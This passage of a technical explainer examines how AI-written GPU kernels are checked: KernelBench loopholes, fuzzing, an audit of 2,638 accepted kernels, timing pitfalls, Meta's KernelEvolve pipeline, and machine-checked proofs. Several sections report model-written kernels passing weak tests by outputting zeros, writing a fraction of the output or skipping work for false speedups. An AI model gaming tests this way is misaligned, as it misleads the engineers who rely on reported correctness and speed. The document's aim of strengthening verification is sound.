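Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues described the problem more fully in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks they judged to be contaminated by loopholes. Some kernels that passed the test had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. They also cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which had found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. Some of these tasks compared new kernels with inefficient PyTorch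 code, and others had outputs that were tiny or barely changed from one random input to the next.

The paper introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of starting values, and times them in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a model's weights. On this benchmark, forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and the backward-pass gains were smaller.

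Sakana also added language models that read each kernel and predict whether it is wrong. In tests on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the models were right 73% to 82% of the time. That would be far too unreliable for an acceptance check, but the team uses the models only to choose which kernels to test on a GPU, so a wrong kernel they miss still has to pass the GPU test.

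### How a wrong kernel passes the usual test

Sakana's first evaluation was faulty, but the usual test can accept wrong kernels even when it works as intended. KernelBench, for example, requires only that a kernel's outputs be close to the reference's on five random inputs of a single shape (the dimensions of the arrays). Benchmarks for other chips have adopted similar tests. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google and university researchers, compares TPU kernels with their references on random inputs and accepts differences of about 0.01.

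The softmax bug that Sarkar planted shows how such a test can fail. A GPU kernel reads a row of scores in blocks of fixed size, and if the row doesn't fill the last block, the kernel has to fill the empty slots with some value. For softmax that value should be minus infinity, because *e* raised to minus infinity is 0 and adds nothing to the total. Sarkar's faulty kernel used 0 instead, so each empty slot added *e*⁰, or 1, to the total.

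Suppose each block holds four numbers and the row contains three scores, all 0. The correct output is 1/3 for each score. The faulty kernel counts the empty slot as a fourth score of 0 and returns 1/4. A row of 256 scores fills every block, so the output is correct. Testing five random inputs with 256 scores would therefore not reveal the bug, and neither would testing more inputs of that length.

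Sarkar looked for such bugs by fuzzing, or automatically generating many varied inputs. For each operation, the fuzzer picked sizes from a list that mixed ordinary and awkward values, such as widths of 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation. The faulty softmax failed 13 of 30 random cases. It failed none of 10 cases with only ordinary sizes and 6 of 10 with only awkward sizes, so the choice of sizes mattered more than the number of tests.

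The June 2026 study covered 24 kernels, nine of them with planted bugs. Fuzzing caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty attention kernel and got the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

Sarkar reports that a fixed-shape test passed all nine faulty kernels, but this is hard to accept for one of them. That kernel computes GELU, a function common in neural networks, but omits a factor of 0.5, so it returns twice the correct value. For an input of 1 it gives 1.68 instead of 0.84, which a tolerance of 0.01 would reject at any shape. The study's fixed-shape test must have been looser than KernelBench's, or its inputs must have been very small. The softmax result doesn't have this problem, because that bug affects the output only at some shapes and a fixed-shape test can miss it.

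### Tasks where zeros pass

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that KernelBench's tolerance can let an output of all zeros pass. The benchmark uses the same number for the fixed and relative error allowances, 0.0001 for 32-bit formats and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Zeros pass if every correct value is smaller than the fixed allowance. Of the 60 tasks examined, this was true of 4 in a 16-bit format and 2 in a 32-bit format.

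One of those tasks is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output has to add up to 1, so a typical value is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. Two incorrect kernels in the experiments passed because of this. One applied softmax separately to groups of 1,024 numbers. Each row has 384 such groups, so its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were only about 0.001, still within the tolerance. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.741 times, and for two days the team considered it their best result.

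The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The team investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Neither kernel triggered KernelBench's check for cheating, which detects calls to existing libraries. Nobody had trained the models on this score, so both kernels came from ordinary sampling.

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the whole output:

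√Σ(*x* − *y*)² / √Σ*y*² < 0.02

where *x* is the new kernel's output and *y* the reference. For an output of all zeros, the left side is 1, so it fails however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and test properties that the result must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. Any of these checks would have caught both kernels.

With these checks and new timings, the team re-examined the speedups claimed for GPT-5.6, the strongest model they tested. It had written correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 remaining tasks. The team confirmed speedups on 22 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. Three other claimed speedups disappeared when they timed the kernels again. It's unclear how much the re-verification changed the total, because the paper also gives 22 as the number before verification. Correcting other mistakes had revealed three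 real speedups for convolutions, which may have offset the three that disappeared.

A task can also be so badly designed that a kernel can skip the work and still be correct. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a KernelBench task that multiplies matrices, takes the largest value in each row, and then subtracts the mean of that single value. The mean of a single value is the value itself, so for ordinary inputs the answer is always 0. Language models often noticed this and wrote kernels that only output zeros. Those kernels match the reference on finite inputs, but their speed doesn't measure how well the models can optimize a matrix multiplication. They can be wrong when an input is infinite, because infinity minus infinity is NaN.

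### The audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Sarkar had planted the bugs in the fuzzing study. In August 2026, Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha of E3A Healthcare published an audit of real model-written kernels, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. The kernels come from a public dataset for training models to write Triton, another language for GPU kernels. Shah and Shrestha selected kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums, then removed those that had failed because of the pair's own software setup, leaving 2,638.

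The dataset has no column that records whether a kernel was correct, so the audit treats a kernel as accepted if the dataset lists a speedup for it. The original system should have timed only kernels that passed its test. But at least one kernel with a listed speedup produced output that the audit's software couldn't read, so some of the 2,638 kernels may never have passed a proper correctness test.

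The audit used twelve checks, called gates. The table shows how many kernels failed each gate, both as a count and as a percentage of the kernels that gate applied to.

| Check | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Returns NaN and infinities in the same places as the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct on random and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Works at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
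| Keeps 32-bit running totals when the inputs are 16-bit | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding error in sums stays within a calculated limit | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct in one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats extremely small numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct on inputs chosen to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Gives the same output, byte for byte, on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
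| Leaves the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Correct gradients, for use in training | not applicable | |
| Fits the chip's registers and memory | not applicable | |

Shah and Shrestha found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. Part of that figure depends on the audit's tolerances, so they also counted the kernels with faults that would be violations at any tolerance, and found 1,043, or 39.5%.

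#### Kernels that hide NaN and infinity

Most of the 39.5% comes from one check. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 returned ordinary numbers where the reference returned NaN or infinity. Without that check, the count would fall to 229 kernels, or 8.7%, and the broader figure would fall from 62.1% to 42.9%.

A kernel can easily mishandle NaN and still pass its tests. Many networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. Given NaN, PyTorch's version of this step returns NaN. A kernel that keeps a number if it is greater than 0 and returns 0 otherwise will turn NaN into 0, because the comparison NaN > 0 is false. This kernel matches PyTorch on every ordinary number, and random test inputs contain no NaN.

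Shah and Shrestha use PyTorch's behavior to define what is correct, even if a kernel's author never meant it to handle such inputs, because each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for a particular piece of PyTorch code. They also have a practical reason, which comes from training a model with their own kernels. A mistake in a formula made the model's internal values grow until they became NaN at around step 250, which alerted them to the problem. A kernel that turned NaN into 0 could have let the run continue with corrupted numbers.

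During training, the fault can hide a failure that engineers need to see, but it may never matter in a finished model whose values always stay finite. A team still can't assume that its kernels will never receive an infinity, because attention code uses minus infinity in normal operation to exclude words.

Of the remaining 229 kernels, 126 gave output that changed from run to run, 25 reused the same output memory for different calls, 16 caused a GPU error, and 62 didn't run at all. Shah and Shrestha count the 126 as wrong under any tolerance. That seems too strict, because a varying order of addition can change the output of a kernel that has no bug. Some of the 62 may have failed because of software problems that the audit's filter missed.

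Reusing output memory is a more serious fault, because a second call overwrites the result of the first. One matrix-multiplication kernel with this fault had a recorded speedup of 4.04 times, which Shah and Shrestha attribute to the time saved by not allocating fresh memory.

So 8.7% is too high in some respects, but it leaves out kernels that return plainly wrong numbers, because judging a number wrong requires a tolerance. To study these cases, the researchers examined 31 kernels that the usual test accepted and theirs rejected. They judged 16 to be definitely broken and 8 to be real errors that depend on the tolerance, and set 7 aside as outside the scope of the audit. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so the proportions don't apply to the whole dataset.

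#### Whether the audit was too strict

Because the checker rejected most kernels, Shah and Shrestha tested whether correct ones could pass. They ran it on seven kernels that they had written and tested separately, and all seven passed every check that applied. During this work, the checker also revealed a missing input check in one of their kernels, which they fixed. In a separate test, it rejected nineteen kernels that they had deliberately broken.

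The seven-out-of-seven result for the control kernels is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers had used six of the kernels to set the checker's tolerances, so only the seventh tested those tolerances independently. The check on other shapes applied to just one of the seven. All seven came from people who knew what the checker would look for. A better control would be a set of kernels that experts had written for production without this test in mind. If many of those also turned NaN into 0, the 39.5% would reflect common practice more than the use of language models.

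The comparison with KernelBench's usual test depends less on the control. Of the 2,638 kernels, 2,472 passed the usual test, and 1,487 of those failed the audit. Only 14 kernels passed the audit but failed the usual test. With KernelBench's newer, tighter tolerances, 1,263 kernels still passed the usual test and failed the audit. Tightening the tolerance fixes only a small part of the problem because it can't reveal faults on inputs that the test doesn't include.

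Shah and Shrestha also checked 213 kernels from Sakana's archive that the company had marked correct. Every one failed when the audit included number formats it wasn't designed for. With those formats excluded, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed, 37 of them at other shapes. Only one returned wrong values on the main check of random and extreme inputs. However, the audit took the first suitable kernels in the archive, not the fastest. It could easily have missed kernels that avoid the work, as in the February episode, because those are likely to be among the fastest.

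### Timing errors

A correct kernel's reported speedup can still be wrong. One common cause is timing more than the kernel's execution. The main processor has to prepare each kernel and send it to the accelerator, and a timer in the main program includes that time. Tschand and colleagues found that this overhead can be 10% to 20% of the measured time for TPU kernels that take less than a millisecond.

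Suppose a kernel runs for 0.8 milliseconds and the overhead adds 0.2. If a new kernel takes half as long, the measured time falls from 1.0 to 0.6 milliseconds, so a twofold speedup looks like 1.67 times. The measurement can also overstate the speedup, when a new version reduces the overhead but the computation is no faster. Timing only the work on the accelerator, as JAXBench does, avoids both errors but leaves out a delay that users of the kernel may still experience.

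The state of the chip also affects timing. If a kernel runs repeatedly on the same data, some of that data may stay in the fast cache and make later runs unrealistically quick, so Agarwal and colleagues started each timed run with a cold cache. GPUs also lower their clock speed when idle. An early version of the team's timing code left pauses between runs, which slowed the clock and led them to withdraw a real speedup. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes locking the clock at a fixed speed to prevent this.

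Even when a kernel is timed perfectly, comparing it with a slow baseline can make it look good. PyTorch ordinarily runs operations one at a time, but it can also compile them into faster code first. Sakana reported 186 kernels at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 149 at least as fast as compiled PyTorch. For one type of table lookup, Agarwal and colleagues found that compiling alone cut the time from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A kernel three times as fast as ordinary PyTorch would still be slower than the compiled version.

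The team made ten measurement errors during the project, and each led to a confident but wrong conclusion. Two of them hid real results. In one case, the test gave the reference and the new kernel different random weights, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. The team exposed four of the ten errors by running a handwritten kernel they knew to be good through the whole process.

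#### Speeds that are physically impossible

Physical limits offer another way to catch false speedups. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, so its running time can't be less than

*t* = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth)

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* flags any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than this limit allows. For the large softmax task, the kernel has to read 1.6 billion 2-byte numbers and write just as many, or 6.4 gigabytes in total. This takes about 4.3 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, the rate Agarwal and colleagues consider achievable on their GPU. A speedup of 283 times would be possible only if PyTorch took 1.2 seconds.

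The limit doesn't depend on a list of known tricks, so it can catch new ones, but only in kernels that skip a lot of work. The softmax kernel whose rows added up to 384 still read and wrote every number, so its speed was plausible. For such cases, the system also has a language model compare the code with the intended computation. Catching an exploit early helps because later attempts in the same search tend to copy it.

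### What the rates mean for kernels with stricter checks

The audit's percentages come from one public dataset whose kernels had passed a weak test, so they can't show how many AI-written kernels in production are wrong. A company can test a kernel on all the shapes its models use, reject kernels that hide NaN, and compare the outputs of whole models. Meta, for example, runs further checks on kernels from its own system before production, and some researchers require a mathematical proof. Such checks would probably reject many of the kernels that failed the audit.

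Some faults are also harmless in a particular system. If a model always uses rows of 4,096 numbers, a kernel's failure on rows of 3 doesn't affect it. The program can check the row length before each call and use the old kernel for any other length. This works only as long as someone maintains the check, since another team may later reuse the kernel in a model with different dimensions.

The audit's results help in judging what developers report about their tests. If a company says only that a kernel matched the reference on many random inputs, it may have run a larger version of the test that accepted 1,487 kernels the audit rejected. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know which shapes and number formats the company tested, whether the inputs included infinities, and how large the tolerance was relative to the outputs.

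A test that catches 99% of faulty kernels may still let several through when a search produces thousands of them. A company can estimate how many its tests miss by planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch, as Sarkar did. Publishing that count would give outsiders better evidence than a statement that the kernel passed.

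## Meta's KernelEvolve and the checks it runs before production

Meta reports that it runs AI-written kernels in production. Its KernelEvolve system uses language models to write kernels for the recommendation models that choose which ads people see. The fullest account is a paper, *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Meta's team revised in July. An April engineering blog post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), adds deployment figures.

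### What KernelEvolve writes

Meta runs more than 1,500 ranking models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerator, MTIA. A kernel tuned for one chip can be slow on another or fail to run, so every new model or chip adds to the number of kernels Meta needs. KernelEvolve writes kernels mainly in Triton, which compiles for all three kinds of chip. It can also use lower-level languages such as TLX, an extension of Triton (Guan, Shi and colleagues, *TLX*, 2026). Meta keeps MTIA's design private, so public language models have almost no information about it. KernelEvolve therefore adds manuals and example code to the prompt.

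Many of the kernels do simpler work than matrix multiplication. The ranking models use more than 200 operations to prepare raw data, such as one that converts page IDs into positions in a table. If an accelerator has no kernel for one of these operations, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers, which adds network delay. For one model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds when separate servers prepared the data, and within 61 milliseconds when the program making the request did. So a new kernel can be useful even if it isn't especially fast, as long as its results are correct.

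### How test results steer the search

KernelEvolve scores a kernel by dividing compiled PyTorch's running time by the kernel's, so a score of 2 means the kernel is twice as fast. A kernel that doesn't compile, crashes or gives wrong results scores zero. The system then picks promising kernels and asks a language model to improve them, using error messages and profiling results that show where a kernel spends its time. For example, if a kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory, the system adds documentation about the chip's memory to the next prompt.

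In one search, for a convolution kernel, this process ran for 300 steps. The final version was more than three times as fast as the early ones.

The system's documentation for the language model also includes rules against cheating, such as calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Liao and colleagues say these rules enforce correctness but don't describe a separate program that detects violations.

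### From specification to production

The table lists each step from an engineer's request for a kernel to the kernel's use in production, along with the check that the paper or the blog post documents at that step.

| Step | What happens | Documented check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An engineer names the operation, the chip and the performance goal | Neither a gate nor a review |
| Compilation | A kernel that fails to compile or run scores zero | Automatic gate |
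| Reference comparison | The outputs must match PyTorch's within a tolerance | Automatic gate |
| Speed on production shapes | The average speedup becomes the score | Automatic score, with no minimum for each shape |
| Profiling | The results guide the next version | Neither a gate nor a review |
| Integration | Meta deploys the fastest version for each chip | Neither a gate nor a review |
| Fallback | The program uses the old code for shapes where the new kernel is slower | Automatic choice at run time |
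| Whole-model test | Meta reports some speed results | Neither a gate nor a review |
| Live test | The paper describes none | Neither a gate nor a review |

Neither account documents a human review of a finished kernel, although Meta may well require one.

The PyTorch version defines the correct result, which settles some ambiguities in the specification. One operation sorts numbers into bins. If a number falls exactly on the border between two bins, the paper's formula puts it in the upper bin, but its worked example puts it in the lower one. Random test inputs rarely fall on a border, so a kernel with the wrong rule could still pass.

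### How strict the comparison is

The paper's appendix includes code for a convolution kernel and its test script. The kernel slides a small filter along a user's recent activity and computes a weighted sum at each position. The kernel, the PyTorch reference and the code that creates the test inputs are in one generated file. A conventional program, not a language model, writes the test script for this file, so candidates can't change the timing code. But the paper doesn't say whether the language model can edit the reference or the inputs, which would let it make the test easier.

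The published script tests each kernel at six batch sizes, from 64 to 2,048. The largest batch contains random numbers with the mean and spread of production data, and the smaller batches are slices of it. A kernel has to pass at every size, with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 and a relative tolerance of 0.0005. A typical output for these inputs is about 0.05, so the combined tolerance is about 0.25% of that value. A kernel that returned all zeros would fail this test, although it would pass some KernelBench tasks.

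The team used the same tolerance for 16-bit kernels, which serve the model, and 32-bit kernels, which train it. For an output near 0.05, the tolerance is about four times the gap between neighboring 16-bit numbers, but more than 30,000 times the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers. A training kernel could therefore lose much of its precision and still pass. The paper and the script use tolerances, although Meta's blog post calls the comparison a check of "bitwise accuracy".

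For whole-number outputs, such as table positions, even a small relative tolerance can be too loose. Under the convolution test's tolerance, a kernel could return position 5,002 instead of 5,000 and pass, although the two positions may belong to unrelated pages. Liao and colleagues say that tolerances depend on the number format but don't give the tolerances for whole numbers.

The convolution code also contains a possible bug. The kernel rearranges the filter's weights before using them, and an optional cache saves the rearranged copy for later calls. The cache identifies the weights by their memory address, shape, device and number format, not by their values. Training often changes weights in place, and the kernel would then keep using the old copy. The test script can't catch this because it never changes the weights. The published version has the cache turned off, and the team chose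 this kernel at random from several fast ones, so the bug may never have affected a real model.

### The fused feed-forward kernel

The paper's most detailed test across input shapes is for a feed-forward block in InterFormer, one of Meta's ad-ranking models. The block multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies the GELU function, rescales the result, then multiplies and rescales again. Compiled PyTorch splits part of this work between two kernels and passes over the data in main memory three times. KernelEvolve wrote a fused kernel, which performs several operations in a row on each tile of the data before writing the result to main memory.

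Liao and colleagues compared the two versions in two series of tests. The first varied the batch size for five production configurations. The second kept the batch size at 1,024 and varied the input width, the number of values that describe each item in a sequence.

| Shapes tested | Speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Batch size up to 256 | 2.0 to 2.6 times at its peak |
| Batch size above 512 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
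| Batch size 1,024, width up to 100 | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| Batch size 1,024, width around 200 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Batch size 1,024, width above 200 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

The fused kernel was never slower than PyTorch in these tests. The paper claims a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, but most of its results don't match this. Production models use a batch size of 1,024, and at that size the speedup was only 1.2 to 1.4 times in the five production configurations. In the second series, the speedup reached 1.6 times or more only for narrow inputs.

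The drop around a width of 200 shows why it helps to test many points in a range. According to Liao and colleagues, the tiles almost fill the chip's fast memory at that width, and some data spills into slower memory. Testing only the ends of the production range, widths of 96 and 256, could have missed the drop. The published tests don't cover every combination of batch size, width and sequence length, so there could still be a slowdown between the tested points.

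### Why an average isn't enough

Google's average for the tiling rule could have hidden slowdowns on some shapes, and Meta's convolution results show how large such slowdowns can be. Liao and colleagues timed the 16-bit kernel on nine shapes, including three random ones that it wasn't designed for. Its speedup over the faster of two PyTorch methods averages 1.20 times across the nine shapes. But running each shape once would take 1.55 milliseconds with the new kernel, 38% longer than the 1.12 milliseconds with PyTorch. Most of the time goes to the largest shape, which takes twice as long with the new kernel. Using PyTorch for the two shapes where the new kernel is slower would reduce the total to 0.97 milliseconds, 14% less than with PyTorch alone.

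The published test script requires correct results at every size but scores speed by the average, so the search can miss a slow size. Detecting it requires a separate result for each shape. Liao and colleagues publish far more results by shape than Google did for the tiling rule, but unlike Google, they don't describe a held-out set.

### Falling back to the old code

When the new kernel is slower for inputs of a particular shape, Meta's system can use PyTorch or a chip maker's library instead. In Wukong, another ranking model, one fused kernel is two to four times as fast as PyTorch with up to 64 features, but the advantage disappears as the number of features grows, so the system switches back to PyTorch for larger inputs.

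The rule for switching between the new kernel and PyTorch has to suit the chip. On an older MTIA chip, the new kernel for converting IDs into table positions ran at 0.78 times PyTorch's speed with a batch of 2,000 and 4.07 times with a batch of 50,000. On the newer chip, it was slightly faster than PyTorch with the small batch but slower with the large one. The older chip's rule would therefore run the slower code on the newer chip at both batch sizes.

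One result in the paper also appears to be wrong. The paper lists the new kernel as running at the same speed as PyTorch in one case of an operation that shortens users' activity histories. But the same row gives times of 0.148 milliseconds for PyTorch and 0.313 for the kernel, which makes the kernel less than half as fast. The listed speedup may assume that the system falls back to PyTorch, but the paper doesn't state this assumption.

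A fallback may be necessary for correctness as well as speed, although the paper describes it only as protection against slow kernels. The kernel for converting IDs uses binary search, which halves the remaining entries at each step. It always stops after 20 steps, enough for a table of about a million entries. In a larger table, it could miss an ID that is present and label it unknown. The largest table in the published timings has 10,000 entries.

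### Integration and live results

According to Liao and colleagues, Meta tests kernels for each chip before deploying the fastest version. They list as future work connecting KernelEvolve to Meta's continuous integration system, which tests code changes automatically. For now, an engineer probably has to submit the finished kernel as an ordinary code change, but the paper doesn't describe this step or who approves it.

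The published tests of whole systems measure speed. In an end-to-end production benchmark, the new kernel for shortening activity histories ran twice as fast as PyTorch. The paper does not report any test of whether a ranking model's predictions changed after Meta replaced its kernels. It also does not describe a staged rollout, although it claims that the system enables "safe production rollout".

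KernelEvolve's 100% correctness rates come from simpler tasks. It passed all 480 tests on 160 basic PyTorch operations across three chips, and all 250 KernelBench tasks. The search returns only kernels that have already passed, so these rates show that it found a passing kernel for every task. They don't show whether the kernels are correct on other inputs or how fast they are. The paper details the searches for six basic operations, and only four ended with a kernel faster than PyTorch. Meta's blog post claims that every KernelBench kernel was faster, but the paper gives no speeds for those tasks.

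Meta also reports in the blog post that throughput rose by more than 60% when running the Andromeda ads model on NVIDIA GPUs, and by more than 25% when training another ads model on MTIA. If computing time is the limit, a 60% increase means each request takes 37.5% less time. Doubling the speed of some kernels could produce this gain only if those kernels had taken 75% of the original running time. Meta doesn't list the kernels involved or say whether it measured the gain on live traffic.

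Neither the April post nor the July paper reports a live failure or a rollback. The paper's introduction says it will analyze failures from production use, but the paper describes only failures during the search and input shapes on which kernels ran slowly in benchmarks. Meta may have had no live failures, or it may not have published them.

### When there are too many kernels to read

By the time of the paper, Meta had more than 8,000 Triton kernels, including ones that people wrote. Closely reading every adopted kernel could take a lot of time, even if nobody reads the hundreds of candidates that a search rejects. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* describes how Meta's compiler team uses AI agents to help bring outside changes into its version of Triton, and relies on three levels of testing. Fast tests run on every change. Larger tests run periodically, and the team can trace a slowdown to the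 change that caused it. The most demanding tests use production workloads, and the people responsible for the affected area must approve the measured results, but they don't read every line. The post doesn't mention KernelEvolve, so it isn't evidence that Meta tests KernelEvolve's kernels this way. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) also limits human oversight to "key strategic decision points", but it covers AI-run experiments on models rather than kernels.

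This approach depends on the tests running. PyTorch's post describes a bug that silently skipped some of the fast tests, after which the team began using several testing systems. KernelEvolve's published script has a similar weakness. It fails a kernel only if it finds a recorded accuracy failure, so it counts a size with a missing accuracy result as a pass. Some faults are also easier to find by reading the code. A reviewer could notice that the convolution kernel's cache ignores changes to the weights, but the published test would pass however many times Meta ran it.

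## Machine-checked proofs for AI-written kernels

A mathematical proof could cover the inputs that Meta's tests miss, and a computer can check a proof of any length. In 2026, several research groups had language models write such proofs for GPU kernels.

A proof can also rule out data races that tests miss. *LARK* gives the example of a matrix-multiplication kernel that loads the next tiles without first using a barrier, an instruction that makes the threads wait for one another. A fast thread can then overwrite numbers that a slower thread is still reading. The kernel could pass every test on a particular GPU because the threads there happen to finish reading in time, but NVIDIA's rules for the instructions don't guarantee that they will.

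### What the checker can and can't catch

A machine-checked proof involves four things:

1. The specification defines what the kernel should compute, such as the product of two matrices.
2. The machine model defines what each GPU instruction does.
3. The proof is a series of logical steps from the machine model to the conclusion that the kernel meets the specification.
4. The checker is a small program that verifies each step.

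No one has to trust the language model that writes the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. LARK also rejects a proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The checker could have a bug, as Lean has had before. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

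The checker can't detect a mistake in the specification itself. If a sorting specification required only that the output be in order, which is all LLVM's old tests checked, a routine that lost elements could still have a valid proof.

A mistake in the machine model can also lead to a valid proof about a faulty kernel. The LARK team at first defined one GPU instruction as *e*ˣ, but it computes 2ˣ. To get *e*ˣ from this instruction, a kernel must first multiply *x* by log₂*e*, about 1.44. Under the wrong definition, LARK could have certified a kernel that left out the multiplication and returned 8 instead of about 20.1 for *x* = 3. The team found the mistake by running the instruction on a real GPU with random inputs, so the proofs still depend partly on testing.

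The proof also has to be about the code that runs. LARK translates a kernel's text into Lean, translates it back, and requires the result to match the original byte for byte. Not every project has such a check. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces cryptographic proofs that a particular language model generated a reply, exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. The company doesn't promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

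### How LARK proves a kernel correct

LARK, released in November 2026, uses a machine model and a Lean definition of each PyTorch reference, both of which its developers prepare before any kernel arrives. Language models help write the Lean definitions. No proof shows that these definitions match PyTorch, so the developers test them against PyTorch on random inputs.

LARK then needs three proofs for each kernel. The first shows that the kernel has no data races. Let *W*(*t*) be the memory locations that thread *t* writes between two barriers, and *R*(*t*) the locations it reads. For every two different threads *t* and *u*, LARK requires

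*W*(*t*) ∩ *W*(*u*) = ∅ and *W*(*t*) ∩ *R*(*u*) = ∅

so no thread may write a location that another thread reads or writes in the same period. The order of the threads then can't affect the result, and the other two proofs can treat them as running one after another.

For the second proof, a language model reorganizes the kernel's long list of instructions into loops and larger steps, and proves that the reorganized version does the same thing. In one matrix multiplication, twelve instructions became a short group repeated four times. The third proof shows that the reorganized version computes the same function as the PyTorch reference. If the language model reorganizes the kernel incorrectly, the second proof fails, and LARK doesn't certify the kernel.

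### What LARK certified

The team tested LARK on a benchmark of 12 single-operation tasks in three languages: CUDA, PTX (NVIDIA's lower-level language) and HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). With GLM 5.3, an open-weight language model, LARK certified 10 of the 12 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP and 9 in CUDA. With two smaller models, it certified only three in each language. For five fused kernels in PTX, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed all the proofs and GLM 5.3 completed one.

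The failed runs ended because the model reached its limit on attempts or spending, so a failed proof doesn't mean the kernel was wrong. For example, GLM 5.3 couldn't finish the proof for a batch of matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's GPUs, but it succeeded on AMD's, where the kernel organized its threads more simply.

To test whether LARK would accept faulty kernels, the team introduced a single fault, such as a missing barrier or a wrong loop limit, into each of 42 copies of certified kernels. LARK rejected all 42. The results come from final runs, after the team had corrected some of the premises and the definitions that identify a kernel's output. The corrections suggest that these parts, which users have to trust, also need careful review.

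The team also tried ten kernels from open-source libraries, including vLLM and SGLang, which serve language models. LARK certified nine, but only after the team had adapted them. Eight of the nine adapted versions differ from the originals in what they compute or which inputs they handle. In one vLLM kernel, the team removed the step that unpacks 4-bit weights, so its certificate does not cover that step. Some other changes were minor, such as using 32-bit instead of 64-bit indices, which made no difference at the tested sizes.

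### The race in llm.c

LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's C and CUDA code for training language models. The kernel goes through each row of scores three times. In the last pass, which calculates the final proportions, each thread reads a cell of the output and writes the finished value back to it.

The problem involves threads that have passed the end of the row. They have nothing left to write but still read, so the code has them read the row's last cell to stay within the row. Suppose a row has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and each thread handles the cell with its own number. Thread 6 has no cell, so it reads cell 4, which thread 4 may be writing to at the same time. Thread 6 could get either the old or the new value, but the code discards whichever it gets.

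Comparing outputs can't reveal the race on any input, because the value never reaches the output. LARK rejects harmless races along with harmful ones because it doesn't check whether a thread uses the value it reads. The paper's abstract calls this race a bug, but the main text calls it benign, which seems fairer. The race didn't affect the proportions the kernel returned, but it could have if a later edit had used the value. A one-line fix makes threads past the end of the row skip the read, and LARK certified the kernel with that change.

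A different system, described in *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), would probably have accepted the original. It looks for races by delaying some memory operations, and reports one only if the delay changes the contents of memory afterwards. This avoids false alarms about harmless races, but it can miss a harmful one if none of the delays triggers it.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

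Because LARK assumes exact arithmetic, it can certify kernels that add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, but it leaves rounding and overflow to ordinary tests. It also can't detect a kernel that returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, a common fault in the August 2026 audit of accepted kernels. Proofs over the integers can similarly miss an index that grows past the largest 32-bit value and wraps around to a negative number.

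*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses the rules of 32-bit floating point for addition, multiplication and comparison, but treats the exponential as an unknown function. A proof can then succeed only if the kernel and the reference call the same function on the same input, and the proof holds however the GPU rounds the exponential. The method assumes that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential, which may not be true if they run on different hardware.

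The researchers found several errors that a proof over the real numbers would miss:

- One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with 0. It did this only if the number was less than 0, so it left −0 unchanged, whereas the reference returns 0. The difference can matter, because 1 divided by −0 is minus infinity instead of infinity.
- A softmax kernel used a CUDA function that ignores NaN when finding the largest score, while the reference returns NaN. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two language models tested, made this mistake in all five of its attempts.
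- Another kernel used CUDA's fast approximate exponential instead of the standard one. LARK reads approximate instructions as exact, so it wouldn't notice the difference.

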